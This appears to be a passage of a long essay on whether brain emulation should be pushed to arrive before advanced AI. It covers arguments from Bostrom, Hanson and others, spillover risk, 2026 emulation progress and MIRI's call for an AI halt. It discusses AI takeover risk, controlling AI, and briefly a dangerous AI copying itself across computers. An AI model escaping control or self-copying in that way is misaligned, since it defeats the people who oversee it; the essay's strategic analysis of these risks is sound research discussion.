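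Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make uploads come first. Hardware is hard to influence because the industry is so large. Brain imaging is easier to speed up, since engineers can automate it. She thought the most likely bottleneck was computational neuroscience, which researchers need in order to interpret the images, and that extra funding could help there. But progress in any of the three also speeds up brain-like AI, and she did not claim to know whether that or uploading would gain more. She said only that the idea was worth investigating.

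### Spillover and the second transition

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) extended Bostrom's policy of differential technological development to knowledge in general. They proposed favouring intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Emulation research is hard to classify this way because the same result can both reduce and increase risk.

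In 2014, OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm, was raising money from the public. *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, an online post, applied Hanson's argument that cell modelling should not be the last technology to be ready. Its author had pledged $250 and asked whether to give more. One reply warned that the work could also speed up AI that wasn't an emulation, and suggested that when a question is this hard, donors can do better elsewhere. Better cell models make a sudden upload transition less likely, but they also help people building neuromorphic AI.

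Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took spillover more seriously than any of the earlier writers. He expected engineers to know enough to imitate parts of the cortex well before anyone could faithfully copy a person, so a push for emulation might end in neuromorphic AI instead. He thought this would probably be less safe than AI built on clear principles. People who design a system from scratch usually have to understand how it works, while people who copy pieces of a brain may not. An emulation's builders may understand just as little, but the emulation at least has a human being's motives, which neuromorphic AI lacks.

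Bostrom then asked how much safety people would gain if the push did produce uploads. Supporters claim that people understand human minds better than they would understand an AI. He agreed that this was plausible for an unaltered upload, but argued that knowing what a person can do today is no guide to what they would do after a series of upgrades. Careful engineers, by contrast, might design an AI to stay predictable through such changes. Supporters also claim that uploads inherit human motives. Bostrom replied that capturing those motives might take a very accurate emulation, and that humans can be selfish and cruel. Even an exceptionally virtuous person might behave differently with superhuman abilities and a chance to rule the world.

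Supporters also expect uploads to bring a slower takeoff. Bostrom saw no clear reason why they should, although emulations might need so much computing power that less spare hardware would be left for a sudden expansion. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make a world of uploads more likely to have many competing powers, which he very much doubted was desirable.

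Uploads would also be followed by a second transition, to AI, because AI can eventually become more powerful than any emulation. Bostrom thought uploads would probably make that transition safer. They would be closer to the AI in speed and numbers than biological people are, and might have much more time to prepare. In his example, a team with a six-month lead and a speedup of 100,000 gets 50,000 subjective years to work on controlling AI. But developing uploads first carries the risks of both transitions, and he found it very unclear whether the total was lower than the risk of facing AI directly.

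He concluded that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who

- is very pessimistic that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI;
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a world of many competing powers or the second transition;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes;
- would like superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

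The last condition comes from the many steps emulation requires. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away. Speeding it up therefore matters mainly if AI takes a long time, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that AI would probably arrive first.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if de novo AI comes first. If uploads come first, their arrival carries a 10% risk, and the later AI transition carries a 20% risk for a world that survives. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. In this example, uploads make the AI transition a third less dangerous, but putting them first lowers the total risk by only 2 percentage points, so a little spillover would cancel the benefit.

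Now suppose that a push for uploads sometimes produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40% risk. If *q* is the chance of that, and the push otherwise succeeds, the overall risk is

0.40*q* + 0.28(1 − *q*),

which is below 30% only when *q* is less than one in six. Put another way, the push has to be more than five times as likely to give uploads as to give neuromorphic AI. Adding a chance that it achieves nothing, and de novo AI comes first anyway, doesn't change that ratio.

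The threshold depends heavily on the risk of the second transition. If the uploads are good enough at safety research to cut that risk to 10%, the total for uploads first falls to 19%, and the push is worthwhile even if it has a 50% chance of producing neuromorphic AI. If the second transition's risk is a little above 22%, uploads first has no advantage even without that chance. Someone who thinks the uploads would have Salamon's thousands of years, and would use them well, can therefore accept a high chance of spillover into neuromorphic AI.

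In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes* (2017), Daniel Eth agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI was the least safe of the three routes, but he was more confident than Bostrom that uploads should come before de novo AI. He argued that uploads would be quicker and perhaps cleverer than biological people, and so more likely to build AI safely. He then looked for a technology that helped emulation more than it helped neuromorphic AI, and settled on probes small enough to measure what happens inside individual neurons. Much of the brain's information processing takes place at that scale, so Eth thought emulation was unlikely to succeed without such probes, while neuromorphic AI needs only the brain's broad principles.

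This is a better target than emulation research in general, because it aims to change the ratio that determines the result. But anyone looking for new principles to use in neuromorphic AI would also want recordings from inside living neurons. With the invented figures above, the probes would have to do more than help emulation somewhat more. They would have to leave uploads more than five times as likely as neuromorphic AI, and arrive before anyone had built AI without them.

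## AI progress, brain emulation and the revised proposals, 2014 to 2026

Eth's nanoscale probes could only help if emulation had a real chance of arriving before de novo AI, so the case for them depends on dates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation would arrive by drawing the unknown quantities at random, 100,000 times over, and looking at the spread of results. For each run he drew the level of detail an emulation would need, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future course for computer prices. Together these gave the year in which a project could first afford the hardware. He also drew a starting year for serious scanning research within the next thirty, about ten years for it to succeed, and a much more uncertain period for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation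 has to wait for the slowest of the three:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

In the runs of Sandberg's model in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Using a different set of historical computer prices raised the chance of emulation before 2040 to 10%.

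Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, was less specific about the date, which he put within perhaps a century, but much more confident about the order. He expected other AI to be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrived. *Researcher Returns Diminish* estimates that, at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Three centuries is twenty doublings of an economy that doubles every fifteen years. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. Ems fast enough to live a century per doubling would experience those ten months as a thousand years.

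Hanson gave two replies to the objection that a million em researchers, each running at a million times human speed, would finish the job almost at once. The first was that each of them would cost at least a million times as much to run as an em at human speed. The second was that, where anyone has measured it, research progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, so a million times as many researchers make only a thousand times as much progress. If he is right, the uploads that Salamon and Shulman wanted to put to work on AI safety would also achieve much less than one would expect from their numbers.

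Hanson had given the book at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raised this to 80%. He thought AI would improve gradually, through many small innovations, and would leave plenty of work for ems whenever they came. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put AI at least a century away. In a later restatement of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicted an economic transition sometime in the next few centuries and allowed that the cause may be a more alien kind of AI than ems. He did not retract the 2016 forecast there, but his prediction no longer depended on ems coming first.

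### Emulation and AI in 2026

Max Schons, a physician who led a long report on the state of brain emulation, summarises the field for general readers in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He describes models of several animals, but none of the models is close to complete. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 memo that draws on his report, adds details on the roundworm.

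| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | What a leading model does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete | Basic crawling | Learning, and any particular worm's individuality |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Responds to sugar, feeds and grooms | Flight, courtship and learning; most of the model brain is switched off |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small regions only | Simulates 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex | The rest of the brain |
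| Human | 86 billion | None | Ran for five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of normal speed | Real wiring, which the modellers guessed from a coarse scan, and most of the synapses |

In Sandberg's model, sufficiently powerful computers usually arrived last, but Schons thinks the main shortage is now data. Even 1980s hardware could simulate a few thousand simple neurons, enough for a worm. But researchers need recordings of living brains to set the neurons' parameters, and the best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons, for a few minutes, while it is held still. It now looks more likely that the computers will be ready before the neuroscience, the reverse of the order Hanson had hoped for.

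Mapping has improved much faster than recording. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a map of the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that paying people to check the computer's tracing of neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, partly because an AI tool from Google cuts the checking by a factor of about 80.

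Schons suggests that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive in the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data without any one person's memories or personality, which means it would not strictly be an upload.

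Most existing models also keep the strength of every synapse fixed. According to the memo, such an emulation of a human might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. The rules for how synapses change over hours and days depend on gene activity and protein synthesis. These rules are hard to observe because the imaging methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone after years on a powerful drug, recognisably the same person but with altered emotions and habits of learning. That is a serious problem for a safety plan that relies on the upload making the choices its original would have made.

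AI has progressed much faster. According to the memo, AGI will arrive within the next 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which leaves little overlap with the likely dates for a human emulation. "Halfway to human level" was not a precise measure, but Hanson's forecast is very hard to defend when AGI may be that close and nobody has emulated a worm that can learn.

### Yudkowsky's conclusion and his reasons

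Yudkowsky's main prediction, that AI would come before anyone could upload and upgrade a human, looks right. AI has not yet surpassed people at everything, so emulation could still come first, but it is hard to see how without a long halt to AI development. In early 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave uploading a 1% chance of arriving before AGI.

His reasons have held up less well. He was right that an emulation needs far more computing power than an AI doing the same work. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the data-centre chips that AI companies use, and that AI would be cheaper by orders of magnitude. But he also expected AI researchers to learn how to build minds from detailed pictures of neural circuits. Instead, AI arrived first with little help from neuroscience, and it did not come from brain scans. Artificial neural networks were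 loosely inspired by biology long ago, but, as Schons points out, language models process information quite differently from brains.

This is some evidence against the spillover argument, though weaker than it looks. People who fear spillover can reply that brain emulation hasn't got far enough to produce anything worth using in AI. Researchers close to emulating a person would know much more about how brains learn, and past experience is a poor guide to what AI companies could do with that knowledge.

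Yudkowsky's comparison between scaling up a bird and building a 747 fits today's AI even less well. He used it to argue that nobody could build greater intelligence while intelligence remained mysterious. Developers have since trained enormous networks on vast amounts of data, adjusting billions of numbers until the results improved. They did this without copying a brain and without a theory that explains in any detail how the finished systems think.

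Yudkowsky's joking law of mad science, and his worry about researchers accumulating methods they didn't understand, better describe what happened. Both support his forecast that AI would arrive before whole-brain emulation, but they also make that outcome more worrying, because the people who build the first very capable AI may not know how to make it Friendly.

### Attempts to speed up emulation

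As people came to expect advanced AI sooner, some decided to speed up emulation rather than give up on it. In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether this could work. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of the meeting, lists three conditions that the strategy depends on: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to accelerate emulation greatly, and that effort must not create other serious risks. The participants voted on project proposals, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

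Speakers disagreed widely about how difficult emulation would be. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, with a scan costing less than $100 million. Barry Bentley, a bioengineer, reported that only about 1% of roundworm neuron pairs with correlated activity have a synapse between them. If other kinds of signalling explain the correlation in many of the remaining pairs, even a perfect wiring map will miss a lot of what the brain does.

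David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, which he thought might produce uploads before 2040 if money were unlimited. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records his argument that a scan can ignore most of what is inside a cell. People react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much farther than across a synapse, so the other signals involved must be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across cell membranes. But a scan probably has to measure dozens of kinds of membrane protein, because these respond to signals in different ways, and Dalrymple was about 70% confident that this would be an obstacle. A commenter objected that his argument covers reactions of about three seconds, while most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may require synapses to change.

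Dalrymple estimates that imaging a brain and spinal cord with light microscopes would take $120 billion of equipment. His plan expands the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that ordinary light can show the synapses, which increases its volume from 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. Each microscope covers 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. X-rays from particle accelerators might do the job with $3 billion of equipment, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein. The X-ray method therefore works only if the shapes of cells and synapses reveal which proteins they contain, and researchers would have to measure the proteins in at least some samples to find out.

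Sandberg, who took part in the discussion, was more worried about the research process. When a simulation does not match the living tissue, the fault may lie in the software, the scan, the recording or some biological process that nobody thought to include. A team could keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fits. Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record an organoid while it is alive, then scan it and try to reproduce it.

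Supporters have also proposed new uses for uploads that don't require them to become superintelligent. Digital people could check an AI's work faster than biological people can, and a world with them would be at less of a disadvantage against AI. Demand for AI would be lower if digital people could do the same jobs. Digital people's fear of being stolen and enslaved might also lead governments to police large computers, which would help if a dangerous AI tried to copy itself.

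All of this depends on uploads being cheap and reasonably fast. The memo estimates that running one would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at a top speed of about five times human speed. Each hour of an upload's experience would then cost at least $4,000, so it would usually be better to hire a person. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give uploads 20 years of extra time instead of 4,000. Costs may fall a long way, as Hanson expected, but if uploads arrive in the middle of a race with AI, there won't be much time for that to happen.

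Opponents think that emulation research does harm by default, for a reason similar to Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI. An emulation must be almost entirely accurate before anyone can trust it as a person, but partial knowledge of how the brain learns could be useful to AI companies much earlier. A research programme might therefore do harm at every stage except the last, which most ambitious programmes never reach. Copying the brain without understanding it would not avoid this problem, because tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy part of one. A project of this size is also unlikely to keep its methods secret for many years.

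Shortcuts such as using machine learning to fill in whatever the scan missed can make matters worse, because engineers will find it easier to make the system competent than to make it human. The result might act like the original person for half a minute and then drift as nonhuman learning methods take over. Engineers could leave learning out altogether, which would give AI companies less to copy, but then the upload couldn't remember the work it did that morning. Most of what makes an upload useful for safety research would also make the knowledge behind it useful to AI developers.

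This objection is strongest when AI developers are short of ideas. In 2026 they are making rapid progress without much neuroscience, so a little more neuroscience may not change when advanced AI arrives by much. That rapid progress also means a push for emulation has little chance of succeeding first.

### Halting AI to make time

Yudkowsky's own institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave priority in its mission and strategy update to an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans (MIRI, 2024). A footnote reported that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think people should not attempt to align such an AI at their present level of ability. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, for example through uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that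 progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster, and that without an international suspension of frontier AI research, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was "extremely likely".

This sounds like the nervous speaker of 2006, and it partly concedes his point. Yudkowsky had objected to waiting because it would leave Friendly AI research undone. People did that research, but his own institute judges that they didn't get far enough. In the earlier formula's terms, MIRI believes that *b*, the chance of a good outcome if AI comes first, is very small and that research will not raise it in time. If so, raising *p*, the chance that uploads come first, becomes much more valuable by comparison.

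But the speaker wanted to raise *p* by developing emulation faster than AI, and Yudkowsky still has good reason to think that this can't be done. MIRI instead wants governments to hold back AI. Its plan therefore depends much more on politics than on neuroscience, and in 2006 Yudkowsky thought that stopping a technology completely was unworkable. He has changed his mind more about what to attempt than about which technology is easier.

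The halt might have to be very long. By Schons's figures, a generic human emulation is more than twenty years away and could be seventy, and an upload of a particular person would take longer. Biological enhancement might be quicker. A long halt would also bring back the spillover problem, because with large AI projects suspended, emulation research could become one of the main sources of new ideas for anyone trying to build AI in secret. If the halt is likely to be short or fragile, there is a case for training emulation researchers now so that they can use the time, but that would also start the spillover sooner.

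Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the institute should have taken this direction much earlier. Dai recalls urging it in 2004 to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and study ways to amplify human intelligence. He thinks its later plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team working quickly and in secret could miss problems nobody knew to look for. One reply to Dai is that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. Uploads could also speed up unsafe AI, unless the halt applies to whoever employs them.

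### Uploads made by AI

Advanced AI could also develop uploads. The memo estimates that this would take at least about a year from the arrival of AGI, because much of the work is physical. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, so learning and checking the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Done one after another, these stages would take 7 to 20 months, provided factories can supply tens of thousands of microscopes. More intelligence would speed up the analysis, but the tissue would still need several weeks of chemical preparation.

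This reverses the order the uploads-first camp wanted and returns to Moravec's story, in which a robot surgeon does the uploading. Yudkowsky had also suggested building the 747 and having it upgrade the bird, but he meant the upgrade to come after people had built a Friendly AI. If people can trust an AI to copy a human mind faithfully, they have already solved much of the problem they wanted uploads for. Otherwise, they have to check that it hasn't altered the person's values, using a brain scan and model that the same AI helped to produce.

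A less demanding plan would halt general AI when specialised systems are already very good at neuroscience but can't take over the world. Google's tracing tool is a modest example of one. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up neuron tracing, because emulation requires dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Even with this help, the halt would probably have to last many years.
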